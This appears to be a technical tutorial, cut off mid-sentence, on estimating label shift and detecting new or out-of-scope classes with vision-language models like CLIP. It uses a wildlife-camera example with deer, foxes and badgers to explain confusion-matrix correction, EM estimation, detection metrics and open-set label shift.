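# Detecting label shift and new classes with vision-language models

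## Changed proportions, new classes and foreign inputs

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Its developers train it on labelled examples of every class, usually assuming that later pictures will come from the same kind of source, with the classes in the same proportions. This assumption tends to fail after deployment. Some classes become more common and others rarer, new classes appear, and a camera or upload form also takes in pictures unrelated to the task. Research on the changed proportions is called label-shift estimation, while research on inputs from outside the list is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and is mostly a separate literature.

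Vision-language models are relevant to both problems. They learn from images paired with text, so they can match a picture against any class name a user types, or generate a name for what the picture contains. They can therefore recognise a class with no labelled examples if someone or something supplies its name.

### A wildlife camera

Suppose a nature reserve trains a trail-camera classifier on equal numbers of deer and fox photographs. A year later, 70% of the animals that pass the camera are foxes and 30% are deer. Then badgers move in, and the mixture becomes 24% deer, 56% foxes and 20% badgers. Later, snow changes the background of every picture, and a passing car triggers the camera.

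Let $x$ be an image and $y$ its class, and let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the distribution after deployment. Let $K$ be the set of known classes (deer and fox) and $S$ the set of classes the reserve wants the system to recognise, here all of the reserve's wild mammals.

| Name | At the camera | Statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label shift | Foxes go from 50% to 70% | $q(y) \neq p(y)$, while $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$ |
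| Covariate shift | Snow, or a new infrared camera | $q(x) \neq p(x)$, while the classes and $p(y \mid x)$ stay the same |
| Unseen in-distribution class | Badgers | $y \in S$ but $y \notin K$, so $p(y) = 0$ and $q(y) > 0$ |
| Out-of-scope input | The car | $y \notin S$ |

The definitions of label shift and covariate shift follow *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018). The two are easy to confuse because both change the distribution of images, $p(x)$. Label shift keeps $p(x \mid y)$ fixed, so the joint distribution becomes $q(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. For example, foxes appear in more of the images but look the same as before. Covariate shift keeps $p(y \mid x)$ fixed, so the joint distribution becomes $q(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. The images differ, but any given image has the same probability of showing a fox as before.

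Suppose the original classifier gives a blurred photograph taken at dusk a 60% chance of being a deer and a 40% chance of being a fox, and that these probabilities were accurate at training time. After the label shift, Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the ratio of the new proportion to the old, which is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for deer and 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for foxes. This gives 0.36 and 0.56, which rescale to 39% deer and 61% fox, so the most likely class for the same photograph changes from deer to fox. Under pure covariate shift, the probability of deer would have stayed at 60%.

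Lipton and colleagues argue that label shift suits problems in which the class causes the observation, as a disease causes symptoms or an object causes an image. In their example, a pneumonia classifier is trained on X-rays when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and the following January it flags 5% of patients. Since the model is the same, the patient population must have changed. The true rate may well exceed 5%, because a model with an outdated base rate should underestimate pneumonia when the X-ray is ambiguous.

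At real camera sites, label shift rarely occurs alone. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed 546 fixed cameras, each for at least six months, and found that both the mix of species and the backgrounds changed from one interval to the next. The strict label-shift assumption, that appearance within each species stays exactly constant, is therefore an idealisation even at a single site. Ordinary retraining handled these changes badly. In a preliminary test on 20 cameras, a model fine-tuned on all the labelled images so far averaged 53.2% accuracy on the following interval, against 75.8% for the same model without fine-tuning. A recipe that changed fewer parameters and corrected for rare classes raised accuracy to 82.2%, so part of the drop came from scarce and imbalanced training data.

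### Why badgers break the label-shift assumption

Lipton and colleagues also require every class with $q(y) > 0$ to have $p(y) > 0$. Badgers violate this condition, so the ratio used to correct for label shift, $w(y) = q(y)/p(y)$, is 0.2/0 for them, which is undefined.

Avoiding the division by zero would not solve the problem. Reweighting makes the old training set resemble the new month by counting each fox photograph more heavily and each deer photograph less, but no choice of weights can add badger photographs to a set that has none. The equation $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$ also has no meaning for badgers, because the training distribution contains no badger images to compare with the new ones.

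The failure can also be invisible in the classifier's outputs. Suppose the classifier never confuses deer with foxes and labels every badger "fox". In the month with badgers, its outputs are 24% deer and 76% fox. A label shift to 24% deer and 76% foxes, with no badgers, would produce the same percentages.

*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) relaxed the condition. In open-set label shift, each of the $k$ known classes keeps its appearance and has a training probability of at least some $c > 0$. One further class, $k+1$, has training probability zero but may appear after deployment. The paper's motivating example is a diagnostic system that receives COVID-19 cases for the first time. The definition fits the badgers well, but estimating how many there are requires further assumptions about how they differ from deer and foxes.

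It does not separate the badgers from the car. The car also has $p(y) = 0$, so if both turn up in the same month, both fall into class $k+1$. Nothing in the training distribution distinguishes them. They differ only in that $S$ includes badgers and not cars, and the people who run the camera choose what $S$ includes. A traffic authority with the same camera on the same track would include cars and exclude badgers.

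Published camera-trap benchmarks often rule out foreign inputs and new classes in advance. Jeon and colleagues kept only images with a single species and no humans or vehicles, which removed under 2% of the images, and their main experiments give the model a list of the species to expect at each site. This set-up is reasonable for studying change over time, but its accuracy figures don't measure how a model handles vehicles and are little guide to how it handles an unexpected species. New species are a practical concern, and *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) lists rare species that newly appear in a monitored area among the reasons classifiers need to adapt.

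### What "out-of-distribution" usually means

Terms vary between papers, but many use "semantic shift" for the arrival of new classes. *T-QPM* (2026) gives the example of an elephant shown to a cat-and-dog classifier, and contrasts this with covariate shift, such as a dog picture with added noise. *OODBench* (2026) defines semantic shift more narrowly, as training and test label sets with no class in common. That definition would exclude the reserve, because deer and foxes are still there when the badgers arrive. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses "class label shift" to mean that the class names in a query are coarser than those in the stored reference data, which is unrelated to class proportions.

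The most consequential variation is in the meaning of "out-of-distribution" (OOD). In older work, it described a test image from a distribution other than the training distribution. That definition is not useful for a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images, which very probably include badgers and cars. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines the term relative to the task. The user supplies a list of class names, and an image is OOD if it belongs to none of them, whatever the model saw in pre-training. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the standard definition for this kind of model, and *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) still uses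 an image and a list of names as the detector's inputs.

The list-based definition is convenient because a benchmark needs only two sets of labels that do not overlap. It also makes the badger and the car equivalent. Neither is on the list "deer, fox", so both are OOD, and a detector is scored as correct for rejecting both. If the reserve adds "badger" to the list, every badger photograph becomes in-distribution, even though the images are the same. Researchers dispute whether a list of names is an adequate definition, but most published results use it.

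The reserve wants to count the badgers but delete the car. From here on, "unseen in-distribution class" therefore refers to cases like the badger, "out-of-scope input" to cases like the car, and "OOD" to both, as in published results. The terms are still awkward in one way, because a badger is in-distribution for the task but OOD for the list.

### How CLIP turns names into a classifier

CLIP is the contrastive vision-language model behind most of this research. OpenAI released it with the paper *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). Its image encoder and text encoder each output a vector (an embedding) in the same space. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. Within a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings for the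 $N$ real pairs and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

To build a classifier for the reserve, a user writes one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a fox.", and runs each through the text encoder. Let $s_c(x)$ be the cosine similarity between the embedding of image $x$ and that of the sentence for class $c$. CLIP then converts the similarities into probabilities with a softmax:

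$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(s_c(x)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j \in K} \exp\left(s_j(x)/\tau\right)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and let training adjust it, capping the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives the trained model's score as 100 times the cosine similarity, which corresponds to $\tau = 0.01$.

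Suppose a fox photograph has similarity 0.29 to the fox sentence and 0.23 to the deer sentence (all similarities here are invented). With $\tau = 0.01$ the scores are 29 and 23, and the softmax gives "fox" 99.8%. A badger photograph with 0.24 for fox and 0.21 for deer gets 95% for "fox". The car, with 0.18 for deer and 0.17 for fox, gets 73% for "deer". The probabilities over the listed names always sum to one, even when none of the names is correct. Ming and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a tree that CLIP classifies as a bird. Knowing which name to add is the hard part, but if the user adds "A photo of a badger." and the badger photograph has similarity 0.30 to it, "badger" gets 99.7%.

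The softmax also discards information that might have helped detect the car. It depends only on the differences between similarities, so an image with similarities of 0.08 and 0.07 gets the same 73% as one with 0.18 and 0.17, even though it matches both sentences far less well. De la Jara and colleagues call the absolute strength of the best match its *level*, and the margin by which it stands out from the other names its *sharpness*. The largest softmax probability retains only sharpness. Ming and colleagues use it with $\tau = 1$ as a detection score called maximum concept matching (MCM).

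The wording of the prompts also affects CLIP's accuracy. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a" raised accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 everyday classes, by 1.3 percentage points over bare class names, and that averaging 80 different templates added another 3.5. Bare names can be ambiguous. In ImageNet, for example, "crane" can mean the construction machine or the bird. With the right wording, CLIP reached 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images, about as good as a well-known network trained on all of them. It did poorly on satellite images and tumour detection.

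Results for wildlife fall in between. Jeon and colleagues built this kind of classifier from BioCLIP 2, a model of the same type trained on biological images, using the common names of the species at each site. Accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 of the 546 cameras and fell between 50% and 80% at another 162. A correct list of names, which was assumed in the main experiments, therefore does not guarantee high accuracy.

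### Models that write the answer

A generative vision-language model, such as GPT-4o or the open-source Qwen3-VL, takes an image, usually with an instruction, and produces text one piece at a time. Shown the badger photograph and asked what animal it contains, such a model can output "badger" even though no one supplied the word, whereas a contrastive model can only score text it is given. Radford and colleagues first tried training a model to predict the words of each caption, but dropped this approach because it was inefficient. The model learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that ignored word order, and switching that baseline to the contrastive objective made it another four times faster.

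When a model answers in free text, its answers must be mapped to classes, and the mapping method can greatly affect its score. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-OneVision on 625 ImageNet classes, changing only the prompt and how they interpreted the answers. The model scored 43.4% when the prompt listed all 1,000 class names and any answer outside the list counted as wrong. Replacing each of those answers with the listed name whose text embedding was nearest raised the score to 52.7%. The score reached 62.0% when the prompt contained no list, only a few sample answers to show the level of detail, and answers were mapped to the nearest class name in the same way.

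The mapping suits a benchmark in which nearly every image belongs to a listed class. At the reserve, it would do harm by replacing "badger", the one useful word in the output, with the nearest listed name, "fox" or "deer".

In that study, the contrastive models were still more accurate on a fixed list of classes. After the researchers corrected the labels, the largest SigLIP 2 model (a later relative of CLIP) scored 87.1% and GPT-4o scored 82.4%. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, so the gap may be different with current models.

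### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each image a score, higher for images that look more like the known classes, and accepts those above a threshold. Most papers report two metrics. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random known-class image scores higher than a random out-of-distribution (OOD) image, with ties counting half. Random scores would give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class images, so lower is better.

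Suppose a test set has 20 photographs of known classes, deer and foxes, of which ten score 0.9, nine score 0.7 and one scores 0.4. It also has ten OOD images, four badgers that all score 0.8 and six cars that all score 0.3. This gives 20 × 10 = 200 pairs of a known and an OOD image. The ten known images at 0.9 score higher than all ten OOD images, and the other ten score higher than only the six cars. The known image therefore scores higher in 100 + 60 = 160 of the 200 pairs, so AUROC is 0.80. A threshold of 0.7 accepts 19 of the 20 known images (95%) and four of the ten OOD images, the badgers, so FPR95 is 40%.

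| OOD images | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 badgers | 0.50 | 100% |
| 6 cars | 1.00 | 0% |
| All ten | 0.80 | 40% |

The scoring rule detects cars perfectly and is useless for badgers, but the combined row makes it look mediocre. With nine badgers and one car, its AUROC would have been 0.55. *In or Out?* (2023) gives every OOD class equal weight in the average, regardless of how many images it has, which here would give 0.75 and 50%. That removes the effect of group size but still mixes the two kinds of input.

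Results on real images can vary widely between OOD datasets. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN, an older detector that uses no text, on a network trained on ten classes of small everyday photographs. They set one threshold to accept 95% of images from those classes. At that threshold, ODIN also accepted 4.3% of the images from one OOD dataset, 11.4% from a second and 50.9% from a third, which consists of photographed house numbers. AUROC on the third dataset was still 0.90.

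The same paper notes that papers differ in which group they count as "positive". Some treat OOD images as the positives, and FPR95 then means the share of known images that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the example above, catching all ten OOD images requires a threshold over 0.8, which rejects half of the deer and foxes. FPR95 is therefore 50%, compared with 40% when known images are the positives.

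Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common OOD images are. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) counts this as an advantage of AUROC, but it is a drawback for whoever has to look through the rejected images. In a month with 1,000 images of deer and foxes and 50 OOD images, a detector with an FPR95 of 40% rejects 30 of the OOD images and 50 of the deer and fox images, so most of the rejected images are false alarms.

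Published scores also transfer poorly from one list of known classes to another. De la Jara and colleagues tested seven detectors on seventeen datasets with CLIP, and every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset. On a set of bird species, MCM accepted 23% of OOD images, while a score that keeps the level of the best match accepted 2%. On ImageNet, MCM was the better of the two. In one of the image collections traditionally used as OOD data for ImageNet, they found a duplicate of an ImageNet photograph, so the same picture was in-distribution under one label and OOD under another. When they used maximum cosine similarity alone, between 93.7% and 99.3% of the images in those collections passed the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet. They take this as a sign that images with labels from outside the list need not look different from images inside it, not as an estimate of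 how many images are mislabelled.

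## Estimating changed proportions of the known classes

After deployment the reserve has thousands of unlabeled photographs, so it cannot count deer and foxes directly, but it can count how often the classifier outputs each name. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of deer and 20% of foxes as "deer". On the training mixture, which is half deer and half foxes, it labels 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55% of images as "deer". A year later it labels 410 of 1,000 new images as "deer", or 41%.

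### Testing for a change

If the proportions had stayed the same, the predicted-deer rate in a sample of 1,000 would vary by chance around 55%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45 / 1000}$, about 1.6 percentage points. The observed rate is 14 points lower (z ≈ 8.9), far more than chance would plausibly produce. This treats the 55% as exact. If the reserve had measured it on a separate set of 1,000 images, a two-sample test would give z ≈ 6.3. Trail cameras also tend to photograph the same animal several times, so 1,000 images carry less information than 1,000 independent ones, and the real z would be lower still.

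Lipton and colleagues proved that this test is valid when label shift holds, the training data cover every class, and the classifier's confusion matrix (the table of how often it gives each label to each true class) is invertible. Under these conditions, the predicted-class frequencies change if and only if the class proportions change. In their experiment with handwritten digits, they removed a varying fraction of the fives from the training and validation sets and compared the classifier's outputs on validation and test images. False alarms stayed at the chosen rate when no fives were removed. When half were removed, the test detected the shift more often than an established test that compared the images themselves, and training the classifier further made the test more sensitive. Comparing outputs is easier because each image contributes a single label instead of hundreds of pixel values.

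Changes other than label shift can also produce a significant result. Suppose the mixture is still half deer and half foxes, but because of snow the classifier now calls only 62% of the deer "deer". The predicted rate is 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 41%, as before. Lipton and colleagues present this sensitivity as a useful by-product of the test, but the correction below assumes label shift, which the test does not verify.

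### Correcting with a confusion matrix

If deer and foxes look the same as they did in training, the classifier should still call 90% of deer and 20% of foxes "deer". Let $q$ be the new share of deer. Then

$$0.9\,q + 0.2\,(1 - q) = 0.41,$$

so $q = 0.21/0.7 = 0.30$. The new mixture is 30% deer and 70% foxes, although the classifier labelled 41% of the images "deer".

Lipton and colleagues call the general method black-box shift estimation. For $k$ classes, let $\hat{y}$ be the predicted label. The equation becomes a linear system with one row per predicted label:

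$$q(\hat{y} = i) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p(\hat{y} = i \mid y = j)\; q(y = j)$$

The left side comes from counting the classifier's predicted labels on the new images. The conditional probabilities are estimated from labelled images held out of training, and solving the system gives $q(y)$. The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, because the matrix accounts for its errors, but it has to distinguish the classes. If it labelled 50% of deer and 50% of foxes "deer", every mixture of the two would produce the same proportions of predicted labels, and the system would have no unique solution.

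A weak classifier also magnifies sampling error. In the example, the predicted rate of 41% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Dividing this by 0.7, the difference between 90% and 20%, gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the deer share, or a 95% margin of about 4 points. For a classifier that labelled 60% of deer and 50% of foxes as deer, the divisor would be 0.1 and the margin about 31 points. Errors in the matrix also widen the margin. If the reserve had measured the 90% and the 20% on only 100 labelled images of each species, the first classifier's margin would be about 9 points instead of 4.

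The paper's error bound has the same structure. Let $w$ be the vector of ratios $q(y)/p(y)$, $\hat{w}$ its estimate, $n$ the number of labelled images behind the matrix and $m$ the number of new images. With high probability,

$$\lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert^2 \le \frac{C}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\lVert w \rVert^2 \log n}{n} + \frac{k \log m}{m}\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of joint probabilities $p(\hat{y}, y)$. It falls to zero when the classifier cannot separate some of the classes. The term $\lVert w \rVert^2$ grows when a class that was rare in training becomes common, so Lipton and colleagues recommend building the labelled set with equal numbers of each class if nothing is known about future proportions.

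The estimated proportion of a rare class can be negative. If the classifier labeled only 15% of the new images "deer", the equation would give −7% deer, because the expected share of "deer" labels is at least 20% for any mixture of deer and foxes. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, then retrain the classifier with the estimated ratios as weights on the training images. They also advise correcting only after the test has detected a shift, since a noisy correction can harm a classifier that was working well.

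### Estimating proportions from probabilities

Counting labels gives a clear picture of a deer the same weight as an unclear one. An older method, from *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002), uses the classifier's probabilities instead. This expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between guessing the missing labels and re-estimating the proportions from those guesses. Let $f_j(x_i)$ be the probability the classifier assigns to class $j$ for image $x_i$.

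1. Start from the training proportions, $q_j^{(0)} = p_j$.
2. Adjust every image's probabilities to the current estimate, using Bayes' rule:

$$g_{ij} = \frac{\left(q_j^{(t)}/p_j\right) f_j(x_i)}{\sum_{l} \left(q_l^{(t)}/p_l\right) f_l(x_i)}$$

3. Average the adjusted probabilities over the $m$ new images to get the next estimate:

$$q_j^{(t+1)} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} g_{ij}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops moving.

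Han, Ye and colleagues (2026) adapt the procedure to CLIP in *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* and give the likelihood it is based on. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood is $\sum_i \log \sum_j (q_j/p_j)\, f_j(x_i)$, and the steps above are used to find the proportions that maximize this sum.

Suppose the reserve's classifier outputs only two levels of confidence. On training data, 45 of every 55 images it called "deer" were deer, so it gives those images an 82% probability of deer. 5 of every 45 it called "fox" were deer, so it gives those 11%. With 410 new images at the first level and 590 at the second, the first average probability of deer is 0.41 × 0.82 + 0.59 × 0.11, or about 40%. Using 40% in step 2 lowers every image's probability of deer, and the next average is 35%. The two after that are 33% and 32%, and the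 sequence settles at 30%, the same as the confusion matrix estimate.

The two methods agree here because the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 82% of the images with an 82% score are deer. If the classifier were instead overconfident and gave 99% to every label it outputs, EM would treat the labels as almost error-free and estimate 41% deer, which is almost no correction. Black-box shift estimation would still return 30%, because its error rates come from labelled images rather than the classifier's confidence. EM can use more of the information in good probabilities, but they have to be checked first, which also takes labelled data.

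### CLIP has no training proportions to correct

Step 2 divides by $p_j$, the share of each class in the training data. For the reserve's own classifier, each share is 50%. CLIP has no such shares, because the user chose the names "deer" and "fox" only after it was trained, but it still favours some names over others. In *OTTER*, Shin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report that two versions of CLIP produced skewed predictions for the Abyssinian and Persian cat classes on a pet dataset with equal numbers of each breed. They attribute such skews to the mixture of classes in the pre-training data, which users usually cannot inspect.

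A small labelled set avoids the problem in principle, because the confusion-matrix method needs only the error rates for each class. Shin and colleagues tried this with ten labelled images per class. They estimated the proportions with black-box shift estimation and then adjusted CLIP's predictions to match. The adjustment made CLIP less accurate on 13 of 17 image datasets, and on the pet dataset accuracy fell from 83.8% to 71.4%. This is probably because the matrix has too many entries to estimate well from so few labels. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it has a million entries, but ten images per class provide only 10,000 labels.

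Shin and colleagues' method takes a batch of images and a list of proportions, and assigns images to classes so that the totals match and the product of the assigned probabilities is as large as possible. Suppose the user knows that two photographs show one deer and one fox, and CLIP gives the first a 40% probability of being a deer and the second 10%. Classified separately, both would be labelled foxes. With the totals fixed, the method labels the first as the deer, because 0.4 × 0.9 is larger than 0.6 × 0.1. When given the true proportions, the method raised accuracy by nearly 5 points on average over the 17 datasets, and to 88.8% on the pet dataset. The earlier *Improving Zero-Shot Models with Label Distribution Priors* (2022) also uses proportions supplied by the user, and trains a small add-on module to make CLIP's predictions follow them. Both methods need the proportions as input,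 so the reserve cannot use them to find out what its proportions are.

Chapman, Dayoub and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Class Distribution Shift for Reliable Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, predicted the class proportions, using CLIP to describe scenes rather than to classify them. They studied object detectors for robots and cars that are trained on labelled street scenes and then used elsewhere. They scored each labelled image against prompts such as "a photo of a bus" and fitted two linear regressions from those scores, one to the number of objects of each class and one to their relative shares. They then fed the average scores of the unlabelled images into both regressions and combined the two predictions. Because the regressions are fitted to labelled scenes, the method does not require CLIP's own class prior.

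The combined prediction consistently understated the change, so Chapman and colleagues squared the predicted factor of change for each class and rescaled the results, a step they describe as a heuristic. If the regressions moved a class from 20% to 30% of objects, the factor of 1.5 became 2.25 before rescaling. The resulting estimates were generally much closer to the truth than the old proportions were, reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch between two distributions) by a factor of three to four. The tests covered twelve pairings of driving datasets and seven splits of a video that a student recorded over nine months. Better proportions also improved the detector. When the team adapted it from one driving dataset to a larger one, its mean average precision (a standard detection score out of 100) was 35.4 with the old proportions, 39.2 with the predicted ones and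 40.2 with the true ones.

### Tracking proportions in a stream

More recent methods often have no labelled images, so they must either assume CLIP's prior or estimate it from the test images. Han and colleagues assume it is uniform, which makes $p_j$ equal for every class, so it cancels from step 2 of the EM algorithm. Their method, Label Shift Aware Adaptation, keeps CLIP frozen and processes images one at a time, storing CLIP's predictions but not the images. After each image, it runs EM on the stored predictions and combines the result with preset proportions, which have the most weight early in the stream and less as images accumulate. The weights depend on the total length of the stream, which is known for a benchmark but not for a camera that keeps running.

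On 13 datasets, average accuracy rose from 55.6% to 58.2% with a smaller version of CLIP and from 66.0% to 67.3% with a larger one. OnZeta, an earlier method for streams, reached 55.9% and 66.2%. The margins over OnZeta are 2.2 and 1.1 points, smaller than the 2.91 and 2.02 stated in the paper's text. On ImageNet, the larger model's accuracy rose from 68.8% to 71.3%, half a point above OnZeta.

It is doubtful that these gains come from correcting label shift. Under a uniform prior, Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the estimated share of its class, but the formula that Han and colleagues print divides by that share. With 30% deer in the new month, multiplying lowers the dusk photograph's probability of deer from 60% to 39%, as in the earlier example. Dividing raises it to 78%, although deer are now the rarer animal. Dividing can still help when the test set has equal numbers of each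 class, as in CIFAR-10, one of the 13 datasets. A class with a high estimated share is then one that CLIP predicts too often, and dividing removes some of the excess. The results may therefore show that the method reduces CLIP's bias towards some class names, which is useful, but they give little evidence about whether it would track a real change from deer to foxes.

Other recent methods also mix the two quantities. *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (2026) subtracts an estimated bias from each image's embedding, then estimates the class prior from the new predictions, giving more weight to confident ones, to capture any remaining bias. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) tracks predicted-class frequencies with a moving average and counteracts their drift, because it attributes much of the drift to the model. When a model adapts to its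 own predictions, a confident error reinforces itself and skews the next batch further. The test at the start of this section would then give false alarms because it requires a fixed classifier.

*Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bayesian Conditional Priors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids that loop by computing its running statistics only from CLIP's original outputs, not the corrected ones. For images that can have several labels, the method takes the most confident label as an anchor and raises the scores of labels that have tended to appear with it. It adds $\log P(k \mid \text{anchor}) - \log P(k)$ to the score of label $k$. For example, a tennis court makes a tennis racket more likely than a squash racket. With one common version of CLIP, the method gained between 7.1 and 11.1 points of mean average precision, depending on the dataset. The frequencies in the formula are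 averages of CLIP's own probabilities, so they too combine what is in the images with what CLIP tends to predict.

### When most of the listed classes are absent

In the most extreme label shift, a class's share falls to zero. For example, a reserve might list every mammal in the region, then process one night's photographs that show only two species. In *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025) tested methods that adapt CLIP to a batch of unlabelled images, varying how many of the listed classes the batch contained. The table gives accuracy averaged over eleven datasets.

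| Method | 1–4 classes, 64 images | 5–25 classes, 1,000 images | 50–100 classes, 1,000 images | All classes, whole dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unadapted CLIP | 65.2% | 65.2% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| EM-Dirichlet | 68.5% | 64.4% | 33.6% | 29.5% |
| TransCLIP | 38.9% | 56.5% | 64.4% | 70.3% |
| StatA | 70.4% | 69.7% | 69.0% | 69.9% |

TransCLIP and EM-Dirichlet both group the images into clusters, one per class. Zanella and colleagues explain that the usual clustering objective favours clusters of equal size, so when only a few classes are present, it assigns some of their images to absent classes. EM-Dirichlet penalises the number of classes in use, which improves results when few classes are present but greatly worsens them when there are many. Each method did well in roughly the conditions its original paper tested.

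StatA, which Zanella and colleagues proposed, limits how far each class can move away from its text description. It represents a class by a central point in CLIP's embedding space and computes that point as

$$\mu_k = \beta_k v_k + (1 - \beta_k)\, t_k, \qquad \beta_k = \frac{n_k}{n_k + 1},$$

where $t_k$ is the text embedding of the class name, $n_k$ is the number of images currently assigned to the class and $v_k$ is the average of their embeddings. A class with no images keeps its text embedding. With nine images, the average gets 90% of the weight. StatA beat unadapted CLIP on average in every condition, though not on every dataset. It does not report class proportions as such, but it makes weaker assumptions about them than the other two methods.

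The order of the images matters as well as the class proportions, since a camera may photograph the same fox for ten minutes. StatA reached 69.5% on streams with strongly correlated classes and 67.0% on weakly correlated ones, where TDA, a method that adapts by storing examples from the stream, reached 67.7%. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) also tested correlated streams and found that existing methods stayed fairly stable but did not use the information in the class proportions.

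### What happens when badgers arrive

All of these estimators assume that every image belongs to a listed class. In the month with 24% deer, 56% foxes and 20% badgers, suppose that the reserve's original classifier calls 30% of badgers "deer" and the rest "fox". The predicted-deer rate is

$$0.24 \times 0.9 + 0.56 \times 0.2 + 0.20 \times 0.3 = 0.388.$$

Black-box shift estimation solves $0.9\,q + 0.2\,(1 - q) = 0.388$ and returns 26.9% deer and 73.1% foxes. For 1,000 photographs, that means 269 deer and 731 foxes, but the true numbers are 240 deer, 560 foxes and 200 badgers. The method counts the badgers as 29 deer and 171 foxes because that mixture of known animals would produce the same labels. EM with the calibrated two-level probabilities gives the same answer.

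The estimates sum to one for any input, because the predicted frequencies and each column of the confusion matrix sum to one. These badgers also can't produce a negative estimate. The classifier labels 30% of them as deer, which is between its rates of 20% for foxes and 90% for deer, so any mixture of the three species has an expected rate of deer predictions that deer and foxes could produce alone. If every photograph showed a badger, the method would report 14% deer and 86% foxes.

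The test for a change does not help much either. It would reject the original 55%, but it would also reject it after an ordinary shift from deer to foxes. If the reserve compared the month before the badgers came with the month after, it would find that the predicted-deer rate fell from 41% to 38.8%. With 1,000 images in each month, z is about 1.0, a difference that chance could easily produce.

With more known classes, a new class may produce a pattern of predicted labels that no mixture of the known classes can match, and some estimated proportions then become negative. Setting them to zero hides this possible sign of a new class, although rare classes and small samples also cause negative estimates. Lipton and colleagues suggest a stronger check that uses image features instead of predicted labels. It reweights the training images to the estimated proportions and compares their average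 features with those of the new images. If the features distinguish badgers from deer and foxes, no mixture of deer and foxes should match the average features of a set that is one-fifth badgers. Snow in the new images would also cause a mismatch, and the check can't determine how many badgers there are. That requires an estimator that includes a class absent from the training data.

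## Estimating the share of a class that was never labelled

For a month in which a fifth of the animals were badgers, the closed-list estimators returned 27% deer and 73% foxes, because their equations had no term for badgers. Open-set label shift adds one for the extra class, $k+1$, and Garg and colleagues write the new images as a mixture:

$$q(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j\, p(x \mid j) \;+\; q_{k+1}\, q(x \mid k+1)$$

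The labelled images give the distribution of each known class, $p(x \mid j)$, and the unlabelled images give the mixture, $q(x)$. The shares $q_1, \dots, q_{k+1}$ and the distribution of the extra class are unknown. Only the shares need to be estimated, because weighting the known classes by their shares and subtracting them from the mixture leaves the extra class. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each image belongs to it.

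If $q_{k+1} = 0$, the problem is ordinary label shift. If $k = 1$, it is positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, in which the labelled data contain only positives and the unlabelled data mix positives with everything else. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an ecological example in which the labelled data are confirmed sightings of a species and the unlabelled data are records from a wider region where the species is sometimes present.

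### Why the images do not determine the share

The month with 24% deer, 56% foxes and 20% badgers can also be described by moving half of the deer and half of the foxes into the extra class. The mixture is then 12% deer, 28% foxes and 60% "other". One third of "other" is badgers, and the rest is pictures that look exactly like deer and foxes. The images are the same under both descriptions, so it is impossible to tell which is right, however much unlabelled data is available. Liu and colleagues use this construction to prove that the shares are not identifiable without a further assumption. Depending on the fraction moved, the extra class can have any share between 20% and 100%.

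One way out is to assume that some images never come from the extra class. Garg and colleagues prove that, when every class is present, the shares can be identified only if there is a set of images on which the extra class has probability zero and the known classes have linearly independent distributions. They call this weak positivity. It is necessary but not sufficient, because nobody knows in advance which set of images it is. Their counterexample has five types of image and two known classes:

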